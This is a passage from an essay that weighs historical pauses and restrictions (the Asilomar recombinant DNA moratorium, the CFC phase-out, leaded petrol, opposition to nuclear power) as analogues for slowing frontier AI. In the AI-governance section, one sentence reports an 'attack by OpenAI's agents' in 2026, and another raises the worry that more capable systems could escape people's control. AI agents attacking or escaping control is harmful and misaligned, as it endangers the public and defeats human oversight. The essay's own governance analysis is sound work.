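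That same evening the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a containment laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had suggested to reporters that the scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month halt and set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony. In February 1977 the council unanimously passed an ordinance that added a local safety committee and site inspections to the federal rules.

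In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that these months of public bargaining built the trust that let Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry. They may be right, but Harvard and MIT would have drawn companies to the city anyway. The safer conclusion is that a strict local rule, once settled, did not drive the industry away.

The dispute spread to other cities and to Congress, where members had introduced 16 bills on the subject by 1978. Congress passed no restrictive law, but Berg spent much of those years at hearings instead of in his laboratory.

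### The experiments that changed minds

Two British scientists presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, rarely passes its genes to other gut bacteria. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ by accident. The strain had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and had lost much of its ability to compete in the gut, and one added gene would not restore that ability. By then, researchers had completed hundreds of recombinant DNA projects without any sign of harm.

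The most direct test came from a team at the NIH led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice in very small doses and can give them tumours. If bacteria carrying a virus's DNA could infect an animal, polyoma in mice was a good place to see it. The experiment went roughly as follows:

1. In a maximum-containment laboratory, the team inserted the complete DNA of polyoma into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and put the plasmid into a weakened strain of K-12.
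2. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others.
3. They tested the mice for antibodies to polyoma, which would reveal an infection even in an animal that looked healthy.
4. For comparison, they gave other mice the virus or its bare DNA.

The bacteria infected none of the mice, while the virus infected them easily. In a companion series, the team used a virus that infects bacteria to carry the polyoma DNA. Some of this material infected mice when injected if it held two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, which lets a cell recover one complete copy. It was still far less infectious than polyoma itself.

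These results were strong evidence against the fear behind the second item in the 1974 letter. If bacteria were an efficient new route for tumour viruses, the test should have shown it. But the test covered only one virus, one weakened strain of bacteria and one host species, so it could not show what bacteria carrying genes for a toxin or a hormone would do, or whether another strain might settle in the gut. Zero infections also do not rule out a low rate of susceptibility. If 3% of animals were susceptible, a test of 100 would still find no infections about one time in 20 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Critics also cited the companion series as evidence that the route existed, even if it was weak.

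The team published the results of the polyoma tests in early 1979, after the rules had begun to loosen, so the tests confirmed a change of mind that had begun with the arguments at Falmouth. The tests were late partly because the rules required a type of laboratory that was then very rare.

The NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. In January 1980 it moved most work with the E. coli strain K-12 to the lowest level of physical containment, and it loosened the rules further in 1982. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them.

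### What the pause cost

Some scientists were delayed for longer than seven months and others hardly at all. Those working outside the two deferred categories could continue throughout. Those who wanted to work with mammalian or viral DNA faced the pause, then about four years of strict rules and a shortage of suitable laboratories. In 1978 a Harvard team travelled to Porton Down, a British government laboratory with the required containment, but failed to obtain the human insulin gene.

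The company Genentech and its partners got bacteria to make human insulin that same year. They had built the gene chemically, so the strictest rules on human DNA did not apply. American regulators approved the product in October 1982. Even if the pause had delayed insulin by its full length, that would account for seven of the 99 months between the letter and the approval. Berg and Singer say products took longer than expected because the experiments were harder than anyone had thought. A reasonable guess is that the pause and the rules together delayed insulin by between a few months and a year, and some research on animal viruses by two or three years.

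Diabetics could use insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime, so a year's delay to the human version did limited harm. Delaying growth hormone may have done more. Until 1985 doctors treated children with hormone taken from the pituitary glands of corpses, and some batches carried Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the brain. The recombinant hormone that replaced it did not carry that risk. If the rules delayed it by even a few months, some children may have died as a result.

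Some critics at the time wanted a much longer slowdown. *Gene Implantation*, by the radical scientists' group Science for the People, argued that the benefits would be worth as much in 25 years as in 20. That is false for anyone who dies of a treatable disease during those five years.

### False alarm or cheap insurance

The ordinary experiments that most laboratories wanted to do were not hazardous. Berg and Singer say that the scientists who had seen no risk were right, and they count millions of experiments without documented harm to public health. The early experiments prove little, because containment might have kept people safe. Researchers later dropped most of the precautions and continued without documented harm, which is much better evidence that the work was safe.

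Restraint therefore had almost no hazard to reduce. It did end some bad habits, such as sucking up virus cultures by mouth, but that did not require a worldwide pause. Judged only in hindsight, Asilomar fails all three tests, and events did not vindicate the people who called for the pause.

Watson drew this conclusion early. He called himself a "jackass" for signing the letter and called the pause "a silly emotional response". He took the lesson that scientists should never postpone experiments with clear future benefits because of dangers nobody can quantify.

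Watson's rule treats a danger that can't be quantified as zero, though nobody in 1974 could quantify the benefits either. The Asilomar statement noted that the techniques had no practical application yet. Watson had also reasoned differently before the pause. At a 1973 meeting on laboratory viruses, a colleague suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for controlling cancer. Watson answered that the dead could easily be people who had no connection with the research.

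In effect, Berg defended the pause as a small sacrifice to guard against a possible danger. He told a television interviewer in 1977 that it had been right "in that time and place", though he would not say whether he would do it again. He and Singer later argued that openness had been worthwhile because officials accepted rules that could be loosened as knowledge grew. This claim is hard to assess because the letter may have saved biologists from harsh laws, but it also helped cause the alarm that made such laws likely.

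Fredrickson holds that a fair judge of the conference must ignore both the absence of harm and the medicines that genetic engineering later produced. By that standard, the pause itself was a sound decision. The scientists knew that SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and that *E. coli* lives in people, but they had almost no data on what a hybrid would do. They stopped two kinds of experiment for seven months. The strict rules of 1977 and 1978 are harder to defend, because specialists had by then concluded that the main fear was misplaced, and the NIH took more than a year to act on that conclusion.

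### What the meeting left out

The organisers kept ethics off the agenda. Berg and Singer say this was deliberate, because time was short and human genetic engineering seemed too remote. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told the scientists that weighing risks against benefits was a social decision they were not competent to make alone. An open letter from Science for the People also demanded a public say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

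Leaving out deliberate misuse was the more serious omission. Scientists had already begun to worry that someone might use the technique to make weapons. In those same years the Soviet government, in breach of a treaty it had signed, was secretly building Biopreparat, an organisation that used genetic engineering to develop germ weapons. Soviet delegates attended Asilomar and praised the unity of science. Every open laboratory may have observed the pause, but it offered no protection against a state that worked in secret. The harmless record of ordinary experiments isn't evidence against that danger. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals.

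By its fiftieth anniversary, Asilomar had become a model for other fields. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that its legacy lies less in any particular rule than in its approach to self-regulation, in which scientists keep the public's trust by governing themselves. The anniversary meeting, held at the same place in February 2025, covered much of what the first had omitted, including biological weapons and the use of AI in biology. It produced no single agreement like that of 1975. Groups of participants issued separate appeals on different subjects, which suggests that consensus is much harder to reach when a meeting includes the questions that Berg's committee excluded.

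### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) attributes the success of the pause to a small community with shared norms, broad agreement that the risks mattered and a narrow technical question. He judged that without similar agreement a moratorium on AI would probably fail, as the 2023 pause letter had, but that a serious incident might change this. The statements of September 2026, which followed the attack by OpenAI's agents, partly support this, though the laboratories have not yet agreed on exactly what to stop.

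Frontier AI resembles the biology of 1974 in that few organisations can do the work. A few companies train the most capable models, so a pause would need the agreement of far fewer people than met at Asilomar. However, a small field does not guarantee agreement. Nuclear physics was also a small field in 1939, when Szilard asked physicists to withhold their results, but some refused and he could not enforce the request.

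The NIH funded the biologists, so a researcher who broke its rules risked losing a grant, and before 1976 hardly anyone stood to make a fortune from getting ahead. AI companies rely on private investment and compete for customers, so a government would need other ways to enforce a slowdown, such as licences or control over chips. Inspectors can count chips, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and nobody has found a safeguard equivalent to using a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory.

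The biologists could also test their fear directly. Feeding bacteria to mice took weeks, put almost nobody in danger and gave an answer that both sides could interpret. AI researchers can test today's models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and could do more of this with an extra year. But the largest fear concerns systems more capable than any that exist. The equivalent of the polyoma experiment would be to build such a system and see whether people could control it. A reassuring result from a weaker model might not apply to a more capable one.

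## CFCs and leaded petrol: warnings that proved right

In 1974, chemists warned that CFCs, then used in spray cans and refrigerators, endangered the ozone layer. The biologists of that year could test their main fear on mice, but the chemists had no comparable experiment because there is only one ozone layer. Some governments restricted CFCs anyway, years before anyone had found a clear loss of ozone. The chemists were later proved right, so the case is among the strongest that supporters of restraint can cite. Experts also warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, but officials overruled them, and it stayed on sale somewhere in the world until 2021. Thomas Midgley, an engineer who worked for General Motors, helped to invent both CFCs and leaded petrol.

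### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Midgley's team developed them as refrigerants in 1928, to replace gases that could poison people or catch fire when a refrigerator leaked. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen. For the same reason, nothing in the lower air breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres above the ground. The stratosphere holds most of the world's ozone, which absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

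Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens next in *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes* (1974):

1. Ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom from a CFC molecule.
2. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
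4. The chlorine atom is free again and repeats the cycle.

Because the chlorine survives each round, one atom can destroy something like 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction ties it up.

Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. If a gas has an average lifetime of 100 years, 61% of it remains 50 years after the last emission (e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61). If people waited for visible damage before stopping emissions, much of the gas causing it would therefore stay in the atmosphere for decades afterward.

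Hardly anyone foresaw that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The British scientist James Lovelock, who first measured CFCs over the open ocean, wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* states that even the possibility of an ozone hole was not appreciated before 1974, but adds that the chemicals' novelty and persistence could have served as warning signs. That is easier to say in hindsight, because many harmless substances would have shown the same signs.

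### A ban on spray cans

Early calculations suggested that if companies kept making CFCs at the rate of the early 1970s, the world would eventually lose about 7 to 13% of its ozone. Manufacturers replied that this was a hypothesis, that nobody had observed any such loss, and that governments should wait a few years for better measurements. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

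The request for more research was fairly reasonable, because estimates of the eventual ozone loss kept changing as chemists remeasured reaction speeds. The US National Academy of Sciences put the loss at about 7% in 1976, over 16% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984.

In 1978, while estimates of ozone loss were still changing, the American government banned CFCs as a propellant in nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for about half of the country's CFC use. Many shoppers had already switched to pumps and roll-ons, and the replacement propellants were cheaper, so the ban cost little. But the ban didn't cover other uses, and world production dipped and then grew again as demand rose for foams, solvents and air conditioning. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely.

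### The hole that the models missed

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. The European Environment Agency calls the discovery "essentially serendipitous" because the research had another purpose.

The early models had included only reactions between gases. Most chlorine in the stratosphere sits in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, that do not destroy ozone. NOAA (2026), the American oceans and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of winds called the polar vortex holds very cold air over Antarctica, and clouds form in it. The two compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into atoms, which destroy ozone within weeks. Susan Solomon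 and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986. In September 1987, research aircraft flew into the hole and found the least ozone where there was the most chlorine monoxide.

Molina and Rowland identified the right chemical but did not foresee where, when or how fast the worst damage would occur. While the official estimate of ozone loss in the next century was falling to between 2 and 4%, Antarctica was already losing a third of its ozone every spring. The lower estimate was falsely reassuring because the models left out a chemical reaction.

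A gap in a theory can also make a danger look too large. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston warned that exhaust from a fleet of supersonic airliners would destroy much of the ozone layer. As chemists corrected the reaction rates, the predicted loss shrank, and in the late 1970s some models showed a small gain. Molina and Rowland's warning about the same layer came a few years later and proved right, but anyone who cites only that case is choosing an example to fit a conclusion, much as people do with the coffee story.

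### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the aircraft results were released. The negotiators had agreed to leave the Antarctic ozone hole out of the talks because nobody had yet established its cause. Rich countries committed to freezing their use of the main CFCs and then halving it by 1999.

Halving emissions of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, would not have stopped the gas from building up in the air. In the mid-1980s, emissions added roughly 5% a year to the amount already there, while natural processes removed about 1%. Half the emissions would still have added 2.5% a year, more than was being removed.

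The members had written the treaty so that they could tighten it as evidence came in, and they soon did. In March 1988 an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the members agreed that rich countries would end production by 2000, and set up a fund to help poorer ones. In 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Members also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive, and every country eventually joined. By November 2026 the members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

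They made exceptions where no good substitute existed. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), delegates were still discussing the continued use of halon 1301, a fire-suppressing gas, in civil aviation.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), one group of substitutes for CFCs, contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15% a year. That October, the members of the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFC use by 80 to 85% over the following decades. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

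### The world avoided

*What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons Had Not Been Regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) estimates what the treaty prevented by simulating a world without it, in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals grows by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Holes form over both poles and last all year. By 2060, sunburn-causing radiation in the northern summer has more than doubled.

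Young and colleagues (2021) used the same growth rate in *The Montreal Protocol Protects the Terrestrial Carbon Sink* and added the effect on plants. CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and ultraviolet light stunts plants, which then take up less carbon dioxide. Together these effects make the simulated world without the treaty about 2.5°C warmer by the end of this century than the one with it. The damaged plants account for 0.5 to 1°C of that difference. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, cites an estimate that the treaty's original measures alone will avoid up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

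*Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol* (van Dijk et al., 2013) estimates that by 2030 the treaty will be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year that the extra ultraviolet radiation would have caused.

The weak point of these simulations is their assumption that production grows 3% a year, which would increase it tenfold between 1987 and 2065 (1.03^78 ≈ 10). People would surely have acted once the holes spread and fair-skinned children burned within minutes. The figures for the 2060s therefore compare the treaty with no response, when the realistic alternative was a later, more hurried one. Estimates for years closer to the present depend less on this assumption. Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) found in *Quantifying the Ozone and Ultraviolet Benefits Already Achieved by the Montreal Protocol* that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been about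 40% larger by 2013.

### What replacing CFCs cost

In the 1980s American industry warned that equipment worth about $135 billion depended on CFCs and that owners might have to scrap much of it early, but most owners did not have to. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency expected a 50% cut in CFCs to cost about $3.55 per kilogram avoided. By 1993 its estimate for a complete and faster phase-out was about $2.45 per kilogram.

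Hammitt (2000) compared earlier cost forecasts with market prices in *Are the Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* and found that analysts had overestimated the cost for the two most common CFCs, but not for CFC-113, a solvent. The popular claim that regulation always costs less than expected is therefore too strong. Costs fell mainly because companies found solutions that nobody had included in the forecasts. For example, some electronics firms that had used CFCs to clean circuit boards found that they didn't need to clean them if they used a different solder. The phase-out also caused problems that no one had planned for, including the smuggling of refrigerant for old car air conditioners.

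*Global Benefits and Costs of the Montreal Protocol*, a 1997 study for the Canadian government, estimated the protocol's worldwide cost up to 2060 at $235 billion. It valued the avoided damage to fisheries, crops and materials at $459 billion, and put no monetary value on some 330,000 avoided deaths from skin cancer. On these figures, the protocol would save more than it cost even if the true cost were nearly twice the estimate. The people who called for limits on CFCs were right that the hazard was real, and the limits reduced it.

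The warnings about CFCs also had good grounds in 1974. The size of the ozone loss was uncertain, but laboratory work supported each step of the chemistry, the gases would last for a century, and people could do without CFCs in hairspray. An immediate ban on CFCs in refrigeration, where they had no ready substitute, would have been much harder to defend, and few people asked for one.

### Recovery, and why averted harm is hard to see

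The ozone layer is recovering slowly. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies stay in place. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third, relative to levels before the hole, since their peak around 2000. The full text of the next assessment, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

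The treaty still allows factories to use some ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that typically 3.6% of production leaks, compared with 0.5% in their reference case. If that continues, it could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while NOAA ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The difference was mostly due to weather, since the polar vortex was unusually strong in 2026. If ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level, the same weather would have produced a hole about 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

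Most people remember an alarm about CFCs in spray cans and have noticed no obvious harm since, so they may mistake an averted danger for a false alarm. Anyone who judges whether past alarms were justified, as the European Environment Agency did with a list of alleged false alarms, can make the same mistake.

The problem is worse when people act early. If the world had given up CFCs in 1975, there would have been no ozone hole, and perhaps nobody would have discovered the cloud reactions that cause it. Sceptics could then have listed the ozone scare alongside the fear of coffee houses, and proving them wrong would have been difficult. Politicians also get little credit for such decisions. Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then executive director of the European Environment Agency, gave one reason in his preface to *Late lessons from early warnings* (edited by Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001). The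 costs of prevention are usually tangible and often short-term, whereas the costs of failing to act are vaguer and usually come later.

The ozone case doesn't entitle advocates of restraint to take credit for every disaster that never happened, because the absence of a disaster doesn't show that restraint prevented it. The ozone case is convincing because it has independent evidence: the chemistry measured inside the ozone hole, where the harm did appear, and the fall in chlorine after CFC production stopped.

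### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Midgley found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment and wastes power. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison. The first objection came in October 1922, when William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned colleagues that exhaust would leave lead dust along busy roads. Leaded petrol went on sale four months later, in February 1923.

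Two years later, five workers at a New Jersey plant that made the additive died, some after violent delirium. Several cities and states banned the fuel. In May 1925 the surgeon general called a conference in Washington, and the manufacturers suspended sales. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. The manufacturers answered that careful handling would protect workers, that nobody had shown any harm to the public, and that the country needed better fuel.

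A government committee then examined 252 men, most of them drivers and garage workers, over several months. It reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might give a different result and asked for more publicly funded studies. Sales resumed, and the government did not carry out those studies. For about 40 years most of the research came from industry-funded scientists, above all Robert Kehoe, who held that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the product.

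The United States paused leaded petrol for about a year and ran a test. The test failed because it examined adult men for a few months, which could not reveal damage that builds up over years in children's brains. The polyoma experiment worked because the virus would have infected the mice within weeks if it had spread.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as was natural. The EPA began to limit lead in petrol in the 1970s. It helped that lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were fitting to clean up exhaust. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after the Washington conference on leaded petrol.

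*Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. The total depends on how many points a person is assumed to lose for a given amount of lead in the blood, but the harm would still be enormous if the true figure were half as large.

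The pause of the 1920s was too short to show what restraint would have done, but the later phase-out gives some evidence. Between 1976 and 1980, American refiners roughly halved the lead they put in petrol, and the average amount in people's blood fell by 37%. In 1985 the EPA estimated that removing most of the remaining lead would bring benefits worth at least three times the cost. A ban in 1925 would have cost more relative to its benefits, since there were fewer cars and the main alternative, blending petrol with alcohol, was more expensive. Over the following decades, its benefits would still almost certainly have exceeded its costs. What Henderson knew at the time may not have justified a permanent ban, but it did justify the long, independent studies that the government's own committee requested.

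### How far the comparison with AI goes

Both cases are evidence that a warning can deserve weight before anyone can point to victims, because by the time victims appeared, the lead was already in the soil and the chlorine was in the stratosphere. The cases give much less support for slowing frontier AI in particular.

The ban on CFCs let people keep nearly all the benefits of those chemicals, because substitutes could do the same jobs, such as cooling refrigerators. A slowdown in frontier AI would delay medical research, software and whatever else better models might improve, and nobody has a known safe way to provide the same abilities. Regulation did help create the CFC substitutes, since DuPont had little reason to develop them until it expected a ban. A limit on AI might likewise push companies to solve alignment, but chemists in 1987 had the advantage of already knowing which compounds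 to try.

Governments could also measure the hazard and check for cheating. In 2018 scientists noticed that CFC-11 was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected, and the next year others traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. Emissions then fell. No instrument can measure how dangerous an AI model is in a comparable way.

About 20 companies made most of the world's CFCs, and even fewer make frontier AI. This similarity is the part of the comparison that most favours a slowdown. But the incentives were different. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) cites estimates, based on EPA figures, that phasing out CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it nearly $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country took part. The United States therefore had a strong reason to go first, whereas AI laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma.

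## Nuclear power: what opposition cost and what it prevented

Nuclear power is probably the best historical case for people who oppose slowing AI. When governments closed nuclear plants, power companies often burned more coal and gas, which kill far more people for the same amount of electricity. Restrictions on CFCs, by contrast, led companies to switch to safer chemicals.

Protest movements helped stop nuclear power in several countries. Austrians voted in 1978 not to switch on a plant they had already built, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany shut eight reactors within months of the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. The protesters made several claims, some of which held up much better than others.

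### Four warnings

Opponents warned of severe accidents, and several happened. In 1975 an American government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Since then five power reactors have melted down: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the actual rate is nearer 1 in 4,000. This is a rough test of Rasmussen's figure, because he studied only American designs, but opponents had reason to distrust official reassurance. Many of them, however, overestimated how many people a meltdown would kill.

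Opponents of nuclear power also doubted that governments would find anywhere to put spent fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. They were right about the United States, where a 1982 law required the government to start collecting the fuel by 1998. The country still has no permanent site, partly because opponents blocked the one that Congress chose in Nevada. The fuel sits in pools and casks at the plants, and nobody has documented a member of the public dying from it. Finland has built a deep repository, which suggests that the obstacle is mostly political.

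The fear that civilian programmes would spread nuclear weapons also had a basis. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Blocking a power station in Germany did little to reduce this danger, which inspections and export controls addressed much more directly.

Finally, opponents said that nuclear power would cost too much. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey that found an average cost overrun of 241% among American plants begun after 1970. It is unclear how much of this overrun opponents caused themselves by winning delays and stricter rules.

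### Deaths from each source of electricity

The usual way to compare energy sources is by deaths per terawatt-hour, which is roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) gives rates that include air pollution and accidents, among them accidents in mining and transport:

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
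| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The fossil-fuel rates come from a 2007 study of European plants, which have good pollution controls. More recent research on air pollution suggests that the world average could be four to nine times higher. One dam failure in China in 1975 caused almost all the hydropower deaths. The differences between nuclear, wind and solar are too small to mean much.

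In 2013 two climate scientists, Kharecha and Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, used similar rates to estimate how many lives nuclear power had saved. They imagined a world in which fossil fuels had produced all the nuclear electricity of 1971 to 2009:

1. They assigned each reactor a replacement. Coal took over from reactors that ran at more than 65% of their capacity on average, and gas from the rest. This came to about 95% coal worldwide.
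2. They multiplied the lost nuclear output by the death rate of the replacement fuel, which was about 29 per terawatt-hour for coal and 3 for gas.
3. They subtracted the deaths that nuclear power itself would have caused at 0.07 per terawatt-hour, about 4,900 in total.

The result was 1.84 million deaths avoided. The death rate for coal is uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction, so the total is too.

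Benjamin Sovacool and others criticized the comparison. Kharecha and Hansen replied (2013) that they had not assumed nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels. Comparing nuclear power with coal seems fair for the 1970s and 1980s, because wind and solar power were tiny and expensive, but it becomes less fair with every year after about 2010.

Those 1.84 million lives were saved by reactors built despite the opposition. The harm done by the opposition depends on the reactors that were never built. In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) supposed that countries had kept opening 30 gigawatts of reactors a year after 1985, as they did at the peak, and that these had replaced coal. They would have supplied another 69,000 terawatt-hours by 2015 and, at his rate of 60 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, saved about 4.1 million lives. If construction had instead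 kept accelerating as it did from 1960 to 1976, he estimated that 9.5 million lives would have been saved.

These totals are best read as upper limits. Lang's death rate for coal is twice the one Kharecha and Hansen used, and he did not study why construction slowed. American utilities also cancelled coal plants in those years, because electricity demand was growing much more slowly than they had expected. Even if opposition accounted for only a tenth of the shortfall in the smaller scenario, and coal killed at half Lang's rate, opposition would have led to about 200,000 deaths.

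### Closures in Germany and Japan

Studies of closures need fewer assumptions, because the plants existed and researchers can see what replaced them. Germany is a particularly clear case. Its government had recently extended the lives of its reactors. The Fukushima accident then brought an estimated 250,000 protesters onto the streets, and the government reversed its decision within weeks, even though the economics of the plants had not changed.

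Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, examined the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of demand, weather, fuel prices and power-plant output, and used it to predict what each remaining plant would have produced each hour with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* summarises the effects as 15% more output from fossil-fuel plants, 37% more imports and 4% higher wholesale prices.

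The researchers then estimated how much pollution the extra coal had added and how many people that pollution had killed. Their working paper put the toll at 1,100 deaths a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), and the total cost at $12 billion a year. In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, most of it still from deaths.

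The estimate's main weakness is its treatment of wind and solar power. The model subtracts their output from demand and estimates how the other plants would have met the rest. If the closures also led Germany to build wind and solar plants faster, the estimate is too high.

After the Fukushima accident, all of Japan's reactors stopped and utilities bought fossil fuels to replace them, which raised electricity prices more in some regions than in others. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) compared these regions and found that where prices rose more, households used less electricity and more people died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities that hold 28% of the population. If the rest of Japan responded in the same way, the national total would be about 4,500.

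The same paper counts 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and cites a projection of 130 deaths from radiation. By these figures, shutting the reactors killed about three times as many people as the accident and evacuation together, even before counting deaths from the smoke of the replacement fuel. The shutdown estimate rests on a guess, because it extrapolates from big cities to the whole country, but it would have to be about three times too high to reverse the comparison.

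### What the accidents did

At Chernobyl, two workers died almost at once and 28 more died of radiation sickness within weeks. Radioactive iodine got into milk, and a UN scientific committee linked it to roughly 4,800 cases of thyroid cancer in people who were under 18 at the time. Most patients survive this cancer, so Our World in Data expects 96 to 385 deaths from these cases. To calculate its death rate for nuclear power, it assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, where nearly all the deaths resulted from the evacuation.

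Other estimates for Chernobyl are far higher. The World Health Organization suggested 4,000 deaths in 2005, and other reports gave between 16,000 and 60,000. The estimates differ largely in how they treat the effects of small doses of radiation. Under the linear no-threshold model, the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. If a million people each receive 10 millisieverts, about the dose from an abdominal CT scan, and the risk of fatal cancer rises by 5% per sievert, the model predicts 500 deaths (1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05), but there would be none if doses that small do no harm.

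Counting deaths cannot easily settle this, because about 200,000 of those million people will die of cancer anyway, and that number varies by several hundred through chance alone. Kharecha and Hansen report that scientists have conclusively attributed only 43 deaths to Chernobyl's radiation. That figure is therefore a minimum, not an estimate of the total.

The dispute over Chernobyl's death toll makes little difference to the comparison with coal. The rate of 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour implies that reactors have produced about 90,000 terawatt-hours. If Chernobyl killed 60,000 people, the rate rises to about 0.7, which is a quarter of the rate for gas and a small fraction of the rate for coal.

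Deaths are only part of the harm. Chernobyl forced about 350,000 people to move, and Belarus estimated its own losses at $235 billion over 30 years. About 160,000 people left their homes around Fukushima, and in 2016 the Japanese government expected the accident to cost about $190 billion. Aytbaev, Grigoriev and colleagues (2020) concluded that people overstate the direct threat to life from such accidents, but that the disruption is enormous.

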